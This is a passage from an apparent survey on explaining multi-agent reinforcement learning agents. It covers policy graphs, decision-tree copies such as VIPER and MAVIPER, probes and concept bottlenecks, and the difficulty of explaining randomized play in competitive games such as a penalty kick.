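A summary of an agent that reacts to its situation has to include that situation. In *pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents' behaviour*, Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2024) build a policy graph for one player in a cooperative cooking game, where two players prepare, cook and deliver soups in a small kitchen. The analyst describes each state with ten features, two of which concern the partner. The program builds the graph by counting actions and transitions, as before.

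The graph treats the partner as part of the environment, so it needs no joint action. It can be used to answer the same three kinds of question as Hayes and Shah's system. It can also be used to select the player's actions by looking up the current state or the most similar one in the graph. This copy of the player responds to the current state, unlike the tanks' script.

The same group tested such copies in five kitchens, with and without the features about the partner. In most kitchens, the copies did not need these features, although including the partner's location often improved their scores. In a kitchen where neither player could make a soup alone, the copies needed the partner's location to do well. This comparison is a useful way to find out whether a description of one agent has to mention the other.

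The copy's performance also depended on how it chose its actions. When it always took the most common action, it sometimes played better than the original, but in one kitchen it hardly functioned. It matched the original more consistently when it chose actions at random in the proportions the graph recorded. A copy that plays better than the original explains it poorly because it leaves out the original's mistakes.

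The player in this game knows where its partner is and what it is holding. When agents have only partial views, the analyst could easily include a feature that the agent can't observe. Suppose agent A always goes to the obstacle at step 20, and agent B usually arrives there at about the same time, out of A's sight. A graph with a feature for B's location will make it look as if A goes to the obstacle because B is there. To avoid this, the analyst can restrict the features to what A has observed, including anything it may remember.

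Answers from these graphs also cover only the next step. *Intention-aware policy graphs* extends them to longer-term goals. The analyst proposes goals, such as delivering a soup, and the method calculates how strongly the agent's behaviour at each moment suggests that it is pursuing each one. The method can then explain how an action furthers or hinders a goal, without access to the agent's network or reward. If no proposed goal fits some part of the behaviour, the analyst can look there for missing goals.

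However, these are goals of one agent, and a player that brings onions to the pot could be trying to make its own soup or helping with its partner's. The graph would show the same actions in both cases as long as the partner kept cooking. To tell them apart, the analyst could have the partner stop cooking and see whether the player finishes the soup alone.

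## Copying a trained policy into rules or decision trees

The tanks' script and the cook's policy graph could both replace the agents they described. Other methods are designed to produce such a replacement by copying a trained network into a form that people can read, usually a decision tree. The tree reaches an action through a series of questions such as "Is the partner within two metres?" A surrogate policy like this must choose the same actions as the network to explain it, but only needs to earn about as much reward to replace it.

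### Copying one agent

The simplest way to copy the network is to record it playing and fit a tree to its choices. But when the tree plays, its first mistake may lead to a state that the network never reached. The recording has no example of what to do there, so further mistakes are likely.

VIPER, an algorithm from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), avoids this by collecting examples while the tree controls the agent.

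1. Let the current tree play and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network plays.
2. Run the network on each recorded state to find out what it would have done, and add these cases to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new sample from all the data, favouring states where a wrong action is costly.
4. Fit a tree to this sample.
5. Repeat, and keep the best tree from all the rounds.

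In step 3, the chance of drawing a state $s$ is proportional to

$$w(s) = V^{*}(s) - \min_a Q^{*}(s,a)$$

where $V^{*}(s)$ is the reward to expect if the network acts from $s$ onwards, and $Q^{*}$ gives the network's action values. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible action.

Bastani and colleagues use an extreme case to show why the weights matter. In a row of states, the network moves left and turns off the row just before the end to collect a large reward. A copy that always goes left disagrees with the network in only one state, but earns nothing. Always going right earns almost as large a reward at the other end, even though that copy disagrees with the network nearly everywhere. Counting agreements alone would therefore favor the copy that earns nothing.

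The weights also made the trees much smaller. DAGGER, an earlier algorithm, uses the same loop without the weights. It needed a tree with 7,967 nodes (questions and endings together) to play Atari Pong perfectly, while VIPER needed 769.

The formula is still crude. If the network always takes its highest-valued action, the weight is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips, so it has the same weakness. At the fork with two safe paths and a cliff, the weight is 60. A tree that takes the other safe path loses nothing, but VIPER treats this as a serious mistake and may waste a question on correcting it. For networks that don't compute action values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability. The weight then reflects how much more likely the network is to take one action than another, which may differ from how much reward a mistake would lose.

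Their main goal was to prove properties of the copy. Using a checking program on a simplified Pong, the researchers found that the tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. They added one question at the top of the tree and proved that the new tree never loses. The original network didn't make this mistake, so a fault in a copy isn't evidence of a fault in the network. The proof applies only to the tree, so a user who wants that guarantee has to deploy the tree.

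A copy can also be a short program, which can use arithmetic that a tree could only approximate with many questions. According to Bastani and colleagues, the programs produced this way at the time did worse than neural networks even at balancing a pole on a moving cart.

### Copying each member of a team separately

Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, presented two versions of VIPER for several agents. The simpler one, IVIPER, copies one agent at a time. While it copies robot A, A's tree plays alongside the other robots' original networks, which amounts to folding the others into the environment. The weight for agent $i$ becomes

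$$w_i(x) = V_i^{*}(x) - \min_{a_i} Q_i^{*}(x, a_i, a^{*}_{-i})$$

where $x$ contains all the agents' observations and $a^{*}_{-i}$ is what the other networks would do. Milani and colleagues recommend IVIPER when the user wants a readable policy for only one agent, or when the agents don't need to coordinate.

If the agents need to coordinate, copies that are accurate separately can perform poorly as a team. Suppose two robots face ten equally common situations, and the team earns 10 if both choose the right action and nothing otherwise. The decision tree that copies each robot's policy is small, so it gets only eight of the ten situations right. If the two trees make their mistakes in different situations, the team earns the reward in only six.

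| Who acts | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Both networks | 10 |
| One tree and one network | 8 |
| Both trees, wrong in the same two situations | 8 |
| Both trees, wrong in different situations | 6 |

Each tree is 80% accurate in the last two rows. IVIPER does not favor the better pair, because it does not account for which situations the other tree will get wrong. If five robots with this accuracy never made mistakes in the same situation, at least one would be wrong in every situation and the team would earn nothing.

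Two other problems can make the result worse. A network may adapt to its partner's mistakes, for example by going to a door that the partner should have covered, but a small tree may not. The trees may also lead each other into states that neither saw in training. VIPER runs the tree in step 1 to prevent this for a single agent, but IVIPER trains each tree only with network partners, so the problem can return when the trees act together.

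### Growing the trees together

The second algorithm, MAVIPER, makes three changes. First, it collects data with all the trees acting together, so each tree's examples include the results of the other trees' errors.

Second, MAVIPER grows the trees in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a level to A's tree, it fits temporary trees to predict what every finished tree will do in each recorded case. It then drops the cases that too few trees would get right. In the game with three cooperating agents, at least two had to be right. In the two-robot example, requiring both trees to be right would stop A's tree from using questions on situations that B's tree will get wrong anyway, so the two trees' mistakes would tend to fall in the same situations.

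Third, the weight no longer assumes that the other agents act as their networks would. It is an average over their possible actions:

$$w_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\Bigl[\,Q_i^{*}(x, \pi_i^{*}(x), a_{-i}) - \min_{a_i} Q_i^{*}(x, a_i, a_{-i})\Bigr]$$

Milani and colleagues intend this to pick out states that are critical for an agent's interactions with others, but it can have the opposite effect. In the lifting example, A's network lifts because B's does. If B lifts, the team loses 6 when A takes its worst action instead of lifting. If B waits, lifting is A's worst action, so the loss is zero. Averaging the two cases equally gives a weight of 3, compared with 6 under IVIPER. A state in which A could lose 5 whatever B did would keep its weight of 5. MAVIPER would therefore give more weight to the state where A's choice doesn't depend on B.

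When there are opponents, MAVIPER trains each team's trees together and averages the weight over the actions of agents outside the team.

### How well the trees played

Milani and colleagues tested both algorithms in three games in which particles move around a plane. In the first, two defenders must cover two targets, only one of which is real, while an adversary tries to guess which. In the second, three agents must cover three targets without colliding. In the third, two slow predators chase two faster prey. The researchers trained one set of networks per game, ran each copying algorithm ten times with different random seeds, and tested the policies over 100 episodes. They allowed trees up to six levels deep.

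When a single MAVIPER tree of depth six replaced one network, the team kept more than 75% of its original performance in every game. The same was true of IVIPER, except for the adversary in the first game.

Replacing a whole team was harder. The next table shows how teams using depth-four trees did against opponents that still used networks. "Plain imitation" means fitting trees to recordings of the networks, without VIPER's loop.

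| Team and measure | Networks | MAVIPER | IVIPER | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders: share of episodes in which they succeed | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Predators: touches per episode (more is better) | 2.54 | 1.37 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Prey: touches per episode (fewer is better) | 2.54 | 2.78 | 3.36 | 5.82 |

The coordination problem is clearest among the defenders. In trees of depth four, both IVIPER defenders relied mainly on the position of the real target, which makes it hard to cover both targets and helps the adversary guess which one is real. The MAVIPER defenders usually divided the targets between them. In the game with three cooperating agents, MAVIPER's trees did about as well as the others when tested one at a time, but significantly better as a team.

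Even when their trees were grown together, the predators made only 1.37 touches, 54% as many as the networks made, so the 75% figure for single trees doesn't extend to whole teams of trees of this depth. This result doesn't measure how the trees would fare against an opponent that learns to exploit them.

Milani and colleagues also removed MAVIPER's predictions and its new weights, one at a time, and found that both helped. But they ran this test on the defenders, whose weights average over the adversary's actions, so it doesn't show whether averaging over teammates' actions helps.

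These tests evaluate the trees as replacements for the networks, which is how the researchers intended to use them. MAVIPER's trees need more caution as explanations of the networks, because the algorithm is designed not to fit cases that too few trees would get right. In those cases, a tree may behave quite differently from the network.

MAVIPER also has to fit many temporary trees. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025), a later paper on coordinating trees more efficiently, counts IVIPER and MAVIPER as the only earlier multi-agent algorithms based on VIPER.

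### Ranking arguments that a person supplies

Two years before MAVIPER, Kazhdan, Shams and Liò (2020) released *MARLeME*, a software library that copies agents from recordings of their play. In their experiments, each copy was a ranked list of arguments of the form "if this condition holds, this agent should do that". A person writes the arguments in advance, and the program learns only how to rank them.

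1. For each recorded state, find the arguments whose conditions hold.
2. Separate those that recommend what the agent actually did from those that recommend something else.
3. Give each argument in the first group a point over each argument in the second.
4. Discard preferences with too few points, and sort the arguments by the rest. If this leaves the order open, use a default order that the person has supplied.

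When the copy plays, higher-ranked arguments defeat the lower-ranked ones they conflict with, and the agent follows a recommendation that survives.

Kazhdan and colleagues tested this on a simulated football game in which three "takers" try to win the ball from four "keepers". For every taker, the top argument was to tackle the player with the ball when closest to it. The next four arguments were split between marking keepers 2 and 3 for the first taker, but were all about marking keeper 3 for the second and keeper 4 for the third. A user can read the takers' roles directly from these lists, which would be difficult with three separate trees.

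The three copies chose the same action as their originals 86%, 68% and 84% of the time. If these figures cover the same moments, all three matched their originals at once between 38% and 68% of the time, depending on how often their mistakes coincided. The team of copies played somewhat worse than the originals, taking 10.71 seconds on average to end an episode, compared with 9.55.

Each copy also considers arguments about what its teammates should do, which lets it coordinate to some extent. In these experiments, two arguments conflicted if they recommended the same action to different agents. This rule suits takers that need to spread out. But if two robots had to lift an obstacle together, "A should lift" would conflict with "B should lift", so the person would have to write a different rule.

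### Learning the rules themselves

Inductive logic programming requires less from the person, who supplies only the vocabulary. A program searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the recorded actions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a simulated car at an intersection, two warehouse robots, and a game in which two agents keep an adversary away from a target. One rule was, roughly, that a warehouse robot goes forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one square to the north.

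Veronese and colleagues measure how well the rules match the agent using an "activation rate", the share of the agent's actions that the rules recommend in the same state. For the warehouse robots, the rate rose from about 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%. The researchers interpret the rise as a sign that the explanations became more accurate, but at face value, more than 70% of the robots' actions were still not ones the final rules recommended. The rules for loading a shelf were the most reliable, and their rate stayed fairly high in tests on larger warehouses.

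A high rate wouldn't guarantee accuracy either, because the measure ignores wrong recommendations. Rules that recommended every action in every state would score 100%. The search for rules discourages this, but a user should also check how often the rules recommend actions the agent doesn't take.

The researchers also compared agents by how often their rules recommend different actions in the same state. The two warehouse robots became more alike during training for every action except turning right. In the adversary game, the two teammates differed from each other almost as much as they differed from the adversary. Veronese and colleagues suggest that each had learned to cover a different landmark, which is plausible because dividing the landmarks is a good strategy. But the rules could also differ because they copy the agents poorly, even if the agents are identical. To check this, it would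 help to compare sets of rules made from separate recordings of the same agent.

Like the team graphs, the rules can include only features that someone has chosen. For the warehouse, these were shelves, goals, other robots and what a robot was carrying.

### Are readable trees too small for hard tasks?

A tree is readable only if it is small. *SPOT* (2025), a paper on training trees directly, describes a tree of limited size as one a person can follow by hand. The sizes of VIPER's trees suggest that many tasks need larger trees.

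| Task | Nodes | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong, from seven features | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The Pong tree is too large for anyone to read as a whole, but much of its size comes from requiring a perfect score. A tree with 127 nodes already scored 20 out of 21. That is about the largest size Milani and colleagues allowed, since a tree six levels deep can have at most 127 nodes. The copying algorithm may also add to the size. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

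Another disadvantage of copying, as *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out, is that a small tree performs poorly when the network's strategy is too complicated for it. A simpler strategy might suit the tree better, but the copying algorithm doesn't search for one. The alternative is to train the tree directly, for example by letting the agent choose which question to ask next as one of its actions. Milani and colleagues warn that this makes learning harder, especially when other agents already complicate it.

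Size is a problem for a team even if each tree is small. Two trees with 64 endings each give 4,096 combinations. Many of these may never occur, but the trees don't show which ones do. A user who wants to know how the robots coordinate needs a record of their joint behaviour as well, such as the graphs and charts in the earlier sections.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) report more encouraging results for single agents in *ReShap*. They recorded 1,000 episodes per game and fitted trees and two kinds of regression to the networks' choices, without VIPER's loop. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees earned almost exactly as much as two of the networks they copied. In RoadRunner, another Atari game, they earned 98.9% and 102.7% as much. The third network in each game always took the same action, so copying it was trivial.

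These results don't show that readable trees are good enough. Qian and colleagues printed only the top three levels of their trees but scored the full trees. They also asked 50 people to work out a Ms. Pac-Man tree's actions from given feature values. The four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree tests feature 13 first, so participants seem to have seen a different tree.

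In LunarLander, the spacecraft game, higher agreement did not mean higher reward, as in the example of the row of states. A tree agreed with one network in 78% of states and earned 45.6% of the network's reward, while a logistic regression agreed in 73% and earned 198.4%. The regression clearly played better, but the tree is the slightly closer copy for a user who wants to know why the network lands badly.

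The LunarLander trees are also easier to understand, because they test physical quantities. One path fires the main engine if the craft is falling fast enough and isn't rotating too quickly in one direction. The Ms. Pac-Man trees test 16 numbers that a neural network computed from the screen, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers have no explicit meaning. A smaller tree wouldn't help a reader who doesn't know whether "feature 13" refers to a ghost, a wall or the remaining food.

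## Reading what a trained network represents

The "feature 13" in the Ms. Pac-Man tree is an activation, one of the intermediate numbers a network computes to turn an observation into an action. A saliency map links the observation to the output without showing these numbers. To learn what the network computes in between, such as whether a partner is about to arrive, an analyst has to study the activations.

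### Reading, changing and splitting activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from the activations. Suppose the concept is "B is nearby". The analyst runs robot A many times, saves its activations at every step, labels each step yes or no, fits the probe to some of the data and tests it on the rest. Most probes are linear. For each possible answer $k$, a linear probe computes the score

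$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ a list of learned weights. It then picks the answer with the highest score. A more powerful classifier might work out the concept for itself, even if the network hadn't. As a further check, the analyst can train a second probe on the raw observation. If it does equally well, the network may not have computed anything about the concept.

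A probe can detect a concept perfectly even if the policy doesn't use it. For example, if a light on B shows its battery level, A's network may carry that information along with the rest of the image, although A's actions never depend on it.

To test whether the policy uses the concept, the analyst changes the activations and watches what the agent does. One common intervention adds the probe's own weights,

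$$g' = g + w_k$$

which raises the score for answer $k$. If adding the weights for "nearby" makes A start lifting when B is far away, the policy evidently responds to that part of its activations.

Interventions can mislead too. Suppose two of A's activations both equal 1 when B is nearby and 0 otherwise, but the policy uses only the second. A probe that reads the first will always be right, and changing the first will have no effect, even though the policy uses the concept. A large enough change to any activations can also disrupt an agent, so a change in behaviour may have nothing to do with the concept. Researchers therefore compare the effect of intervening with the probe's weights to the effect of intervening with random weights of similar size.

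Probes require someone to choose the concept first, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't. This is a second network that rewrites the activations $g$ as a longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero at any moment, and then rebuilds $g$ from that list. A typical version minimizes

$$\lVert g - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $D$ is the matrix that rebuilds the activations. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding, the second keeps most of the list at zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. With so few entries active at once, each one may match something a person can recognize. The analyst looks at the situations in which an entry is active and gives it a name, which remains a guess until an intervention tests it.

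### Does a puzzle-solving agent plan?

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes and interventions to study an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no separate model of the game in which to try out moves. Earlier work had shown that such agents solve more puzzles when they get extra time before moving, which suggests planning but could have another cause.

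The agent's memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five possible values, which are up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later in the episode, so the probe has to predict the agent's behaviour.

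The probes were trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 others. Probes that read the network's 32 activations for a single square did far better than probes that read the board at that square. This is weak evidence, because an empty floor square contains no information about the agent's route. The more informative result is that probes hardly improved when they also read the activations of the eight surrounding squares. The network seems to store each square's part of the plan at that square.

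When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive updates, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and some changed when they turned out to be blocked. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved. We would expect this if the agent was refining a plan, but it would also happen if the agent was merely settling on a route, good or bad.

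The interventions are stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. At every step, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had taken it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The routes were paths for the agent in one set of levels and for a box in the other.

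| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's path: probe weights | Box's path: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights sent the agent along the long path about 30% of the time, and some sets of random weights worked much better than others. The 56% success rate for the boxes in layer 1 is therefore less impressive than it looks, though the probe's weights did better than random weights in every case. The 200 levels of each kind were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, which limits their variety.

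In another set of levels, pushing the nearest box straight onto its target blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved most of these levels when given extra time, but none without it. Adding the concept "I will step into the corridor" to its activations also let it solve levels that it otherwise failed. A random disturbance might help too, by delaying the push that blocks the corridor, so the researchers again compared the results with those from random weights. In layer 2, adding the concept about the agent's path was highly successful, but adding the one about the box did no better than random weights.

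Together, these results are good evidence that this agent plans, in the sense that it forms, revises and acts on routes. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Chess concepts, old and new

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether it had nevertheless learned human concepts. Chess programmers had written many of these concepts into older programs, so the researchers could label positions automatically and train probes for every part of the network at many points in training.

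The probes could predict many concepts more accurately from the activations than from the board, though rarely perfectly. Many concepts appeared at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's move choices were also changing quickly. McGrath and colleagues also predicted AlphaZero's evaluations of positions from human concepts. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, was the best predictor early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only later.

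McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure correlation, not causation. The probes can show that the activations contain information about king safety, but not that AlphaZero moves its king because of that information. The probes also can't find a concept that people don't already have.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts. They represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations and searched for the sparsest direction that met a set of constraints. Some constraints came from AlphaZero's search through possible moves, so a concept could describe a plan as well as a single position. They kept a direction only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if another AI agent could learn the concept and use it.

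The researchers then turned the concepts into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the fight is, whereas AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four got better at finding its moves.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from only four players. Comparing their scores before and after they studied the examples also can't show whether they learned a particular concept or got used to AlphaZero's style. Because the examples came without a name or definition for the concept, the players may not have learned the same thing that the researchers found in the activations.

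### From one network to a team

In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue that researchers should apply these methods to teams. In their view, policies built to be readable scale badly and often perform worse, whereas probes and interventions work on networks that already exist. An analyst could probe each agent during training to see when it acquires a skill. The analyst could also identify which agents belong together by looking for groups in their activations, perhaps with sparse autoencoders, or in the weights that value decomposition uses to combine their values. Changing the activations might also make agents more cooperative or send them to different sites.

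Poupart and colleagues outline a research programme. They call its directions speculative and report no experiments of their own.

Grouping agents by their activations can also be misleading. If A and B have separately trained networks, the tenth activation in one may not represent the same thing as the tenth in the other, so two robots that behave identically could look unrelated. If they run copies of one network, their activations are comparable, but two robots may look alike only because both are near a fire. Training a probe for the same concept on each network and comparing the probes' outputs would avoid the problem with separately trained networks.

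### Policies that must use named concepts

Most experiments on teams have instead used policies that are readable by design. In a concept bottleneck, the network first predicts a list of named concepts and then uses those predictions to choose an action. Training rewards good play and penalizes wrong concept predictions.

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in a game of tag in which defenders try to keep attackers away from a goal. The concepts describe the opposing team: its strategy, which opponent to pursue, whether an opponent is within range, and each opponent's direction and distance. A "hard" policy chooses its action from these concepts alone. A "soft" policy uses only the first three, plus additional numbers that have no assigned meaning. In some tests, a program with access to the true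 values corrected the policy's mistaken concepts at every step. The table gives the defenders' win rates.

| Game | No concepts | Soft | Hard | Hard, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 2 against 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Simulated, 3 against 3 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Simulated, 5 against 5 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

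The last row shows how named concepts can help locate a fault. The hard policy failed on real robots but won nearly every game once its concepts were correct, so it had been misinterpreting its observations but could still choose actions well. This fault would be much harder to locate in an ordinary network.

The simulated results are weaker evidence that readable policies play better, because the concept policies learned from expert labels that the ordinary policy didn't have. The ordinary policy had also learned very little. On the real robots, it drove in circles and constantly tried to tag, whatever its opponents did.

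The concepts' effects mostly matched their names. Forcing "within range" to yes made the defenders far more likely to try to tag, and changing the predicted strategy moved them to the corresponding side. But a concept's value can also carry information that its name doesn't describe. For example, 0.8 and 0.9 for "within range" both mean yes, but the rest of the network could use the difference between them. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar design to value decomposition, so that concepts about cooperation influence how the team's value is divided.

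### Detecting coordination

Grupen and colleagues used concept bottlenecks to test whether agents coordinate. They replaced the predictions an agent's policy made about its teammate with a fixed value and measured the loss in reward. The thesis *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes the experiments in full.

In a cooking game with ingredients and tools on both sides of the kitchen, one pair of agents had learned to divide the work, with one handling the tomatoes and the other the dishes. Their reward collapsed under the test. In another pair, each agent made soup on its own side, and the test had no effect. When the researchers replaced one concept at a time for agents that coordinated, only the teammate's orientation mattered. An unfamiliar fixed value could have caused this result, so they repeated the test with orientations that had occurred in play and got the same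 result. Agents trained without the orientation concept relied instead on whether their teammate was holding soup.

The same method can identify an agent that contributes nothing. If replacing an agent's concepts about itself doesn't reduce the team's reward, the thesis calls the agent lazy. Like a removal score, this test would be unfair to the two robots in the button example, because it would label both lazy.

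A more complicated case comes from a game in which fruit grows only if somebody cleans a river. The rewards of Agents 1 and 2 rose and fell together under interventions, which suggested that the two were coordinating. A graph connecting interventions with similar effects showed no link between these two agents' concepts about each other, but it did link Agent 1's concepts of the nearest pollution and of Agent 4's orientation. Apparently, Agent 1 waited for Agent 4 to go and clean, then took the fruit that appeared where Agent 4 had been. Without either concept, Agent 1 strayed and collided with Agent 2. The graph shows only that the effects are similar, so the explanation also depends on watching the agents.

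### Concepts that get their names afterwards

Named concepts require an expert to choose them and a source of correct labels. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lets the agents learn their own concepts. Each agent condenses its history into a small set of concepts, and a shared network combines all the agents' concepts into a summary of the situation. The summary determines how much weight each concept gets when an agent estimates the value of its actions. In StarCraft battles, this design matched or beat other training methods. Eight concepts per agent were too few for some of the harder battles, and 24 worked better.

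To name a concept, Sun and colleagues measure how strongly it affects the network's reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as a particular enemy. They then match each part with a different concept. The matching would do this even if each concept mixed information about several parts, so the measured effects are better evidence than the resulting list of names. The names also describe what a concept helps to reconstruct, which may differ from how the agent uses it to choose an action. Editing the concepts during play would test whether the two differ.

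Sun and colleagues also calculate how much each agent depends on each teammate. In one battle with three agents, Agent 1's dependence on Agent 3 rose to 0.541 while Agent 3 was chasing an enemy. An equal split would be 0.5, so this is a small shift on which to base an account of their tactics. The summary combines every agent's concepts, so the agents would have to exchange them at each step, which agents that each act on their own view may not be able to do.

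### Conventions that no single network contains

Suppose robots A and B often meet in a narrow corridor, and training has taught both to keep right. The team earns 10 if they pass each other and 0 if they collide. Neither robot uses the other's position to choose a side. A probe might find B's position in A's activations, but changing it there would not change A's choice. The robots act independently by the test for coordination above, but each one's habit works only because the other has the same habit.

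Changing the robots' choice of side gives a clearer picture, as long as the analyst changes both.

| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps right | 10 | 0 |
| A keeps left | 0 | 10 |

Switching only one robot to the left lowers the team's reward by 10, so a researcher studying one network would conclude that keeping right is essential. But switching both leaves the reward unchanged, because it depends on whether the robots agree, a fact about the pair that neither network needs to represent.

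One experiment by Zabounidis and colleagues comes close to this kind of test. When they forced two defenders to pursue the same attacker, the defenders won less often, whichever attacker it was. A reader who saw only one defender's target could not tell whether that target was a good choice.

A simple way to detect a convention is to replace B with a robot from another training run. If the new robot does equally well with partners from its own run but collides with A, the two runs have probably produced different conventions. Finding out what the conventions are takes more work. Five robots with 20 concepts each have 100 concepts to change individually, but 4,000 pairs to change if each pair comes from two different robots.

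## Explaining agents that compete

In a competitive game, an opponent that notices an agent's habit can exploit it, whereas two robots that meet in a corridor both benefit if they continue to keep right. Most methods for explaining several agents don't account for this exploitation because researchers built them for cooperation. Task charts show which agents work together, and Shapley values divide a reward that a team earned together, but two opponents in a fully competitive game have no joint reward.

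Few explanation methods seem to be designed for competition, but it is hard to be sure because surveys such as *From Individual Decisions to Team Emergence* leave out opponents. EDGE and StateMask can explain one player in a two-player game, and MAVIPER accounts for opponents' possible actions when it copies a team's policies into decision trees.

### One explanation for each opponent

If an opponent's policy is fixed, we can treat it as part of the environment, as we did with a teammate's, and use the single-agent methods unchanged. The explanations then hold only for that opponent. A penalty kick in football shows why this limit matters more in competition. The kicker and the goalkeeper each choose a side at the same moment, and the table gives the chance of a goal. "Left" means the same side of the goal for both players.

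| | Keeper goes left | Keeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Kick right | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If the keeper goes left 70% of the time, kicking left scores 62% of the time and kicking right scores 74%, so the explanation "the kicker goes right because that scores more often" is correct. If the keeper goes left only 30% of the time, kicking left scores 78% of the time and kicking right scores 66%, so the same explanation is false.

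An explanation of a teammate's partner has the same limit, but the partner has no reason to make it false, whereas the keeper does. If the kicker always goes right, the keeper can reduce the scoring rate from 0.74 to 0.6 by always going right too. The explanation was true only because the keeper had not yet responded to the kicker's behaviour.

### When good play is random

Each player can avoid being predictable by choosing at random in the right proportions. Let $q$ be the chance that the keeper goes left. The two kicks are then worth

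$$\text{left: } 0.5q + 0.9(1-q) = 0.9 - 0.4q, \qquad \text{right: } 0.8q + 0.6(1-q) = 0.6 + 0.2q$$

These are equal when $q = 1/2$, and both kicks then score 0.7. Let $p$ be the chance that the kicker goes left. The keeper concedes $0.8 - 0.3p$ by going left and $0.6 + 0.3p$ by going right. These are equal when $p = 1/3$, and both are then 0.7. The two policies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can do better by changing policy alone.

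A user who sees the kicker go left might ask why. Action values can't explain the choice, because both kicks are worth 0.7. HIGHLIGHTS would give the moment an importance of zero and leave it out of its summary. StateMask would find that kicking at random doesn't lower the expected reward. A trained network's values could also mislead the user, since its estimates are rarely exactly equal. If it values left at 0.71 and right at 0.69, a chart of these values will present the estimation error as the reason for the kick.

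The kicker goes left one time in three because other proportions would let the keeper concede less. If the kicker went left half the time, a keeper who always went left would concede only 0.65. If the kicker never went left, a keeper who always went right would concede only 0.6. A useful explanation therefore has to show the proportions and what the opponent would gain if those proportions changed.

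The intuition that agents do more of what they are good at can be misleading when agents compete. Suppose the kicker practises until a kick to the left always scores when the keeper goes right, raising the probability of scoring from 0.9 to 1. In the new equilibrium, the kicker goes left two times in seven, which is less often than before. If the kicker kept to the old proportions, the keeper would now concede more goals by going right than by going left, and so would always go left.

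Only some competitive games require random play. In Go and chess, both players see the whole board and move in turn, so there is always a best policy that picks a definite move. The need for random play arises when players move simultaneously or hide information from each other, as in poker.

### Testing a copy against an opponent that adapts

Random play is also hard for a surrogate policy to copy. A decision tree with a single action at each leaf can't randomize, so the tree that matches the most kicks always goes right. The table compares this tree with three other copies of the equilibrium kicker.

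| Copy | Kicks that match the original's | Score against the equilibrium keeper | Score against a keeper that adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Always left | 33% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Left half the time | 50% | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Left one time in three | 56% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

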